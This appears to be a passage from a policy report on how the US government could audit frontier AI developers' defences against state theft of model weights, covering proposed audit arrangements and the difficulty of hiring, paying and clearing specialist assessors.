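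The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It is less clear whether a firm like Irregular could audit a developer that also pays it to test models. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work, and it failed to stop the fraud that destroyed the company. Congress responded by barring auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same client. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one as a customer would hurt an AI security firm even if it sold only audits.

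### California's registry and the White House accord

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state's Government Operations Agency must set up the registry by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters.

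A registry could help a developer rule out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest. It doesn't show that an auditor can find a tampered accelerator or imitate a foreign intelligence service, since an honest accountant without those skills might meet every standard that CIO Dive lists. SB 813 ties its assessments to state law, and California requires a framework similar to Illinois's, so these assessors would probably also check companies against their own promises. Neither bill calls for a judgment on whether a foreign government could steal the weights.

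President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which puts outside auditors on the national agenda but has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. None of these requires the auditor to consider weight theft or a state attacker. A board committee could ask for a test of defenses against state theft, and would have more power than an Illinois auditor to make the company pay for it.

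The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would create a stronger arrangement by having the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia is studying a similar system. A federal licensing office could ask the NSA to help examine applicants, which would be much harder to arrange for a state registry.

### Proposals for sharing the work

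Audit laws mostly leave the government's knowledge of foreign intelligence services out of the assessment. Several writers have proposed ways to bring it in.

| Proposal | Who would judge the defenses | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo, 2025 | NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, every quarter | Networks, buildings and staff, with some tests starting from an insider's account | Undisclosed flaws and classified methods |
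| The Cipher Brief, 2025 | Nobody formally; a lead agency would offer tailored services | Talks with developers about unreleased models | Classified and unclassified warnings |
| Feith, 2026 | Government, if the company accepts its offer | Whatever the company agrees to | Classified threat intelligence for companies |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026 | Independent examiners stationed inside companies | Continuous presence | Published hazard levels |

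Nevo would give the testing to the agencies that know most about breaking in. Their "live-fire" exercises would use software attacks, physical intrusion and social engineering (tricking staff), including techniques that he argues commercial testers cannot replicate. The government would require developers to fix critical problems quickly. To cover what red teams miss, CISA or CAISI would maintain laboratories for attacking AI hardware, and a center at the NSA would share methods for checking a developer's code for flaws. This plan comes closest to RAND's description of an SL5 assessment, because its testers could use the same methods as a top-tier state.

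The strongest objection is that the tests could expose the undisclosed flaws that make them realistic. A developer with good monitoring might record a flaw as the testers exploited it. The agency would then have to either trust the developer's engineers to keep it secret or let the manufacturer fix it, which would end its use in operations abroad. The testers could instead use flaws that the government was about to disclose, but the tests would then be somewhat easier to defend against.

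Staffing would also be difficult. If five developers each had four exercises a year, and each exercise took 20 people six weeks, the program would need about 50 full-time staff. (The team size and duration are invented.) Those people would otherwise be breaking into foreign networks. A quarterly exercise is also too short to reproduce a year-long intrusion, which is a good reason to start some tests with insider credentials, as Nevo proposes.

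He would eventually have the government build its own SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and have private partners run them as they run the Energy Department's laboratories. Assessors could then influence the design from the start and enter the buildings without a landlord's consent. But the government would be assessing its own facilities, so it would need inspectors as independent as the Energy Department's.

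*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief article written before July 2025, argued for a lighter federal role. Its author feared that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American companies' internal models than American officials do. Under its proposal, agencies would talk to developers about those models, warn them about attackers, and publish voluntary security guidelines like the government's biosafety manual for laboratories. The president would designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency to provide services.

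One model for those services is an Energy Department program called CRISP, in which power companies voluntarily share data about their network traffic and analysts compare it with government intelligence. A version for AI developers might reveal a theft in progress, which an annual audit can't do. The rest of the proposal relies on guidelines, with no one to check whether developers follow them. Federal inspectors draw on the biosafety manual when they inspect laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, but an AI manual would have no inspectors, so a server that a developer had forgotten would go unnoticed.

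In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the House intelligence committee in 2026 that the government and the frontier laboratories need a lasting "compact". The government would supply classified intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and coordinate responses to incidents. The laboratories would meet serious standards for access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response. Feith also proposed that agencies look for young companies whose technology has become important enough to attract foreign spies, and offer them voluntary security assessments. Companies that took classified information or sensitive contracts could face stronger obligations.

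The testimony's most serious weakness is that it doesn't specify which agency would do the assessments or who would check that the laboratories kept their commitments under the compact. Feith cites Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who was secretly setting up his own company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material. Feith says the important question is what changed afterwards. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account could help answer it by trying to collect 2,000 pages and seeing whether anyone noticed, but Google could decline the test under a voluntary compact.

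*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would replace invitations with examiners who work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. A resident examiner would see daily software changes that an annual auditor misses. The hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would describe what a model might do but may not specify which thieves its defenses must stop. Resident examiners can grow too close to the companies they examine. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they supervised.

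### Who decides how much security is enough

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That principle would fix the main defect of the Illinois audit, because officials would choose which attacker a company must defend against, and the company could no longer pass by promising little. Officials wouldn't have to do the testing themselves. The Pentagon, for example, wrote the security rules for its suppliers and planned to have private firms check most of them.

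Belfield (2024) made an early version of the argument for compulsion in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggested that governments could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on submitting to oversight, with stricter protection of weights over time. He expected companies to need their intelligence agencies' help at SL4 and SL5. Developers can ignore free advice, but they need chips to train frontier models, so his condition would give assessors access.

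The best objection to this approach is that it could give the government too much power over developers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that frontier AI poses real national security risks and expects governments to take more control of it. But he warns that trusting them blindly could put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, and he looks for security measures that distribute some of the power. An agency that assessed every developer would know every developer's weaknesses. An administration in a contract dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026, might be tempted to use that knowledge.

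### How a mixed team could run one test

Private testers could keep such a map out of any single agency's hands. But if an intelligence agency wanted to tell a private firm that a particular foreign service likes to recruit maintenance contractors and then collect passwords from shared folders, the firm would need a facility clearance to receive this information, so DCSA would first have to inspect the firm.

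The firm bases a test on the warning. The developer gives one tester a contractor's badge and a basic account, and hides a decoy weight file in its most secure enclave. The tester never reaches the decoy, but in the fifth week she finds a cloud key in a researcher's folder, and it opens the account that holds the forgotten copy of the real weights. She stops there and reports it.

The firm and the agency can each vouch for only part of the result. The firm knows which systems it attacked and which alarms failed. The agency can judge how closely the test resembled the foreign service's methods, but it has to rely on the firm's account of the cluster. They could sign separate statements instead of a single grade, so that the developer's uncleared engineers could read the firm's part and start fixing problems the same day. The developer's contract with the testers could include limits like those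 Illinois allows, to keep the firm's notes from a foreign service.

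## Hiring and keeping people who know machine-learning infrastructure

The tester who found the forgotten weights was good at moving through a company's network, but her team also needed someone who could tell whether the copy was complete and which training jobs would break if the company deleted the account. Few people have done both kinds of work, and agencies compete for them with the developers whose defenses the agencies would assess.

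### The people on one team

The ten posts below are an illustration of what a government assessment team might need.

| Post | Number | Who has such people now |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders who can imitate state hackers | 3 | NSA, CISA's red team, Energy Department |
| Engineers who know schedulers, storage and cluster networks | 2 | Developers, cloud providers, weapons laboratories |
| Chip and firmware researcher | 1 | Chip companies, specialist firms, some agencies |
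| AI researcher who has worked with weights every day | 1 | Developers, a few at CAISI and AISI |
| Inspector of buildings and leaked signals | 1 | Intelligence agencies |
| Counterintelligence officer | 1 | FBI, DCSA |
| Team leader with experience of long red-team exercises | 1 | NSA, CISA, private firms |

The government already employs people who could fill six of these posts. The two cluster engineers, the firmware researcher and the AI researcher are harder to find, because people mostly learn that work inside the companies that build and use the largest clusters.

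Nobody appears to have counted the people who understand both training clusters and the methods of state hackers. The SL5 Task Force's pool of about 100 specialists roughly indicates the size of the field. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) struggled to find experts even in ordinary cybersecurity. Government Executive (2022) quoted a department official as saying that for some kinds of work there were "only so many people in the United States" at expert level.

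### What the government can pay

| Employer or pay scheme | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary federal scale, 2026 | Up to $197,200 |
| US Tech Force, as announced in December 2025 | About $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Federal "critical position" pay, 2026 | Up to $253,100, or more if the president agrees |
| DHS special cyber pay system, at its 2021 launch | Up to $255,800, or $332,100 in rare cases |
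| UK AISI technical posts, 2025 advertisements | About £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Anthropic security engineers, 2025 advertisements | Roughly $300,000 to $400,000, plus stock |

An engineer who moved from an AI developer to the top of the ordinary federal scale might lose half her salary, and stock awards make the gap much wider. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That average includes star researchers, so a typical security engineer probably gets less. An employee with the average award and a $400,000 salary would receive about ten times the top of the federal scale.

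Section 5(a) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for technical AI staff, but it doesn't raise the pay ceilings. An agency could still pay a few people well above the ordinary scale. The White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* approved critical position pay for the investors, engineers and lawyers who work on mineral supplies. Such pay would be at least as easy to justify for assessors of AI security.

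Higher pay ceilings would close only part of the gap with AI developers. Federal agencies can't offer stock in a company whose value may double, so they also need recruits who want something developers can't offer.

### Clearances, citizenship and stock

A recruit who accepts the pay may still have to wait months for a security clearance before starting. Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance, and he was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026). Top secret clearances take longest, and in 2024 and 2025 the fastest 90 percent of those cases took about eight months on average. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs most of the government's background investigations.

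An engineer with other job offers is unlikely to wait eight months to start work. Agencies could let recruits begin with unclassified work, such as building a practice cluster, while investigators check their backgrounds. DHS could also improve its own part of the process. GAO found that two groups of DHS managers shared ways to make hiring decisions faster, but the groups left out the staff who do the hiring and vetting.

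Citizenship rules exclude many candidates. Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, and clearances normally are too. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 37 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States and 38 percent in China. Some have since become citizens, and cluster engineers may differ from researchers, but the figures suggest that a citizens-only team would be unable to recruit much of the field. Britain's civil service has a wider choice because it also admits Irish and many Commonwealth citizens, though sensitive posts have stricter rules.

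Stock also creates a legal problem, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. An engineer who left OpenAI with shares in the company couldn't review it, and reviewing Anthropic might also affect the value of her shares because the companies compete. She would probably have to sell them or get a waiver. If the company is private, she can sell only when it allows a sale. The government can let officials who must sell defer the tax on their gains.

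Ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year. A program with two teams could handle this by sending a new hire to the other developers. Politics may be harder to manage, because engineers at developers will have noticed that Collin Burns's time at Anthropic was one reason he lost the top post at CAISI.

### What hiring programs have achieved

DHS's special pay system for cyber staff is the best test of whether higher pay is enough to hire and keep specialists. Congress authorized it in 2014 so the department could pay outside the ordinary scale, and the department launched it seven years later.

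| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 4 hires, against a goal of 150 offers by the end of September |
| April 2023 | 80 hires |
| June 2024 | 345 offers made, 189 people employed |

The August 2022 figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022), and the April 2023 figures from its *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). CISA's director at the time said that fitting the new system into the whole department had "been a real project". By June 2024, the system had gained about six employees a month since its launch, and fewer than six in ten job offers had led to someone who was on staff at that point. Some of the others who received offers may have accepted and since left, or may not have started yet.

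Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, told Congress that the system had taken too long to launch and that hiring had been slower than expected, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). He also said the system was delivering significant results. The 189 hires may be somewhat encouraging for a department that needs 20 assessors, but they covered many kinds of cyber work, and it is unclear how many of them knew AI clusters.

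Britain's institute recruited faster without high pay. In June 2023 the science department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, according to Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce that became AISI. By late October, he said, the taskforce's staff had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research. AISI later recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. It now has more than 100 technical staff.

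AISI hired people even though its top advertised pay was close to the ordinary American federal ceiling, so people will accept less money for some government work. It could offer them early access to unreleased models and a small organization led by people they respected. London salaries are also lower than San Francisco's, so recruits gave up less pay by joining. An American assessment team could also offer unusual work, since few jobs include permission to attack the best-guarded systems in the industry. However, AISI hired mainly to test models and has yet to show that it can recruit people who break into clusters.

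The US Tech Force is the largest recent American attempt to bring engineers into government agencies, where they serve for two years. When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced it in December 2025, the goal was about 1,000 people. Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that it had brought in about 500 by mid-November 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* that the Pentagon has its own recruiting drive, called War Force, under the program.

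The program shows that the government can hire hundreds of engineers, but its design favors people early in their careers. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) describes guidance with the same preference, including a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early-career workers. A 25-year-old programmer could become an excellent assessor, but probably not within a two-year term that includes a wait for clearance.

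### The reserve of outside experts

Section 5(b) of NSPM-11 gave OPM 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The reserve would be made up of AI experts outside government who support federal work when agencies need them. Because OPM had only to begin this work, it could meet the deadline before the reserve existed.

By early December there was no public sign that the reserve had any members. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the memorandum did not explain how the government would create it. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed clearance times, conflicts over intellectual property and private-sector pay as obstacles. A reserve would ease the pay problem, since members could keep their jobs, but it would worsen the conflicts because they would still work for the companies the government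 wants to assess.

A part-time reserve would also need many members. Outside experts can serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year, or 26 working weeks. If each member gave six weeks, the reserve would need 160 people to supply 960 person-weeks of assessment. Each would need a clearance to use classified intelligence about attackers.

The Army has shown that the government can appoint outside technologists quickly. In June 2025 it swore in four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, as part-time reserve officers. But executives who advise for a few days at a time are easier to borrow from their employers than engineers who must spend weeks working inside a rival company's computing cluster.

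### Staff losses since 2025

CISA lost many of its existing staff while the government was trying to recruit. Nearly 1,000 had left or been removed from active service by mid-2025, according to the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw. Around 600 of them left through a second buyout offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, which also cites an internal memo saying that virtually all of the agency's senior officials had gone. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) likewise says the losses were mainly senior career officials. An assessment program would have needed such people to lead its teams and train other staff.

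In a memo of November 5, 2025, acting director Madhu Gottumukkala wrote that the reductions had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives", according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025). But in January he told Congress that "we have the staff that we need" and that a disciplined mission required a more skilled workforce, not a larger one, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The administration has also said it is returning the agency to its original mission. A smaller, more skilled agency is a reasonable aim, but losing most of its senior staff is unlikely to produce one.

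CISA then began to rebuild its staff. It planned in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people and was extending nearly 200 job offers in June, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). In November the White House said that the agency had added more than 200 people, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived its hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. As of a hearing that month, CISA was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. If 400 more people arrive and nobody else leaves, it would still be about 600 short of that level.

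The administration's plans also conflict with each other. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026) reports that DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that he wanted CISA to have about 2,800 employees, up from about 2,200, but the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 posts. Mullin expected the rebuilding to take at least a year after the Senate confirmed a new director. The Senate did not receive Michael LoSapio's nomination until late November, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. He has run security at Palantir, a software company that works for the military, and has built a team there to defend against state hackers.

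The new staff are unlikely to include many AI specialists. Andersen said he needed "people that can pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). That makes sense for an agency that serves thousands of utilities, but the Georgetown student proposed the opposite, advisers who know AI. CISA was also missing from the White House's AI security task force in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), so an AI specialist who joined CISA might find that other agencies were doing the work she wanted to do.

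Losses at the NSA are harder to measure because its staffing is classified. Press reports in 2025 described a plan to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs as part of reductions across the Defense Department, and the president dismissed the agency's director that April. It is unclear how many of those who left were skilled hackers or knew AI.

CAISI has published no comparable figures, but its leadership has changed repeatedly. Its first director left in February 2025, before the center got its current mission, and Burns and Chris Fall both arrived and left in 2026. Its parent department, Commerce, also plans poorly for cybersecurity staff. In January 2025 GAO found that Commerce fully met three of 15 recommended practices for planning its cyber workforce, while DHS met 14. Commerce doesn't expect to finish some of the remaining work until February 2029. But good planning alone doesn't bring in recruits,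 because DHS had the best score and was still hiring slowly.

### How many assessors the country would need

Suppose the government reviewed eight frontier developers twice a year, with ten people on site for six weeks each time. The number of full-time assessors is

*N* = (*D* × *r* × *p* × *w*) / *H*

where *D* is the number of developers, *r* the reviews of each per year, *p* the people on a team, *w* the weeks a review takes, and *H* the weeks that one assessor works in a year. The work comes to 8 × 2 × 10 × 6 = 960 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 22 people.

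| Change in the assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 22 |
| Only four developers have weights worth this much effort | 480 | 11 |
| Assessors spend 60% of their time on reviews | 960 | 36 |
| Each review lasts 12 weeks | 1,920 | 44 |
| 12-week reviews, and 60% of time on reviews | 1,920 | 73 |

The weakest assumption is that assessors spend all 44 working weeks on site, which would leave them no time to plan tests, write reports, or learn about the next generation of accelerators. Thirty-six assessors is therefore a more realistic estimate than 22 for the same reviews.

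Six weeks is also far too short for assessors to reproduce a year-long state operation, even if they start with an employee's account. Hiring more assessors would make the imitation more realistic, but no affordable number could match the attacker's effort.

Money is a small obstacle. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, 36 assessors would cost $12.6 million a year. Doubling that to compete with developers would cost about $25 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but very little compared with the value of the weights.

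### Small enough to meet, or too hard to fill?

The case for optimism is that a government that hired about 500 engineers in under a year should be able to find 36 assessors. Agencies already employ people suited to most of the posts. If four posts in ten require infrastructure specialists, as in the illustrative team, a program of 36 needs only about 15 specialists. Two engineers from each of eight developers would be enough.

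The case for pessimism is that these 15 people are among the hardest in the country to recruit and keep. Each could earn several times as much elsewhere, and a year of breaking into frontier clusters would make them even more valuable to other employers. Hiring them from developers would also take them away from the defenses the program is supposed to improve.

Turnover is the more serious problem. Suppose each specialist stays two years and the agency needs eight months to clear a replacement. Each post would then be empty for eight of every 32 months, or a quarter of the time. To keep 15 specialists at work, the agency would need 20 posts or would have to start recruiting replacements before anyone left. In a program this small, two resignations in the same month could leave a team with nobody who understands the scheduler.

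The government can probably hire enough people overall, but it will probably struggle to hire specialists in machine-learning infrastructure. An ordinary federal vacancy notice is unlikely to reach them, though a group of 15 is small enough for one respected leader to recruit by telephone, as AISI's founders did with their first researchers.

### Training the staff the government has

Agencies could instead teach their own penetration testers about machine-learning clusters. CISA's testers already know how to steal passwords, move across networks and avoid alarms. They would need to learn how training jobs get access to storage, where checkpoints are saved, and what an intruder could do through a job scheduler. Six months with the engineers who run a weapons laboratory's supercomputer would teach them much of this, but less about how researchers at an AI company behave under time pressure.

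Existing training programs have other goals. Section 5(c) of NSPM-11 orders a curriculum that teaches national security staff to use AI systems and understand their limits, but this would not teach them to attack a cluster. DHS offers students apprenticeships and scholarships of up to $37,000 for graduate degrees, according to ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent*. The DHS programs may produce good assessors in five or ten years.

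Under federal law, an employee who takes a long training course must generally agree to stay for three times its length, so six months of training would commit them to 18 months of work. An agency could also offer a retention bonus. Training suits some posts better than others. An experienced penetration tester can learn to navigate a cluster in months, but learning to find an implant in an accelerator's firmware takes years of practice.

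### Borrowing experts

Agencies can borrow specialists without asking them to change careers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, including the weapons laboratories and parts of RAND, lend staff to agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. A Livermore engineer could join an assessment team without giving up her job. She may already have a clearance, and she would have no stock in a frontier developer.

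The law doesn't cover loans of staff from ordinary companies, but agencies can bring in their engineers in other ways. Small Wars Journal says that cleared engineers from Anthropic work inside the NSA, where they help evaluate and harden commercial frontier models. They could tell the agency a lot about how a developer handles weights, but they couldn't reasonably inspect OpenAI's cluster, because that would expose OpenAI's weaknesses to a competitor's employees.

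Engineers at AI developers could still help without seeing a rival's systems. NSPM-11 asks for a plan for a national security "AI test range", if Congress provides the money. Engineers from several companies could help build a practice cluster there, with worthless weights and the kinds of mistakes they have seen at work. Government testers could learn by trying to steal the weights.
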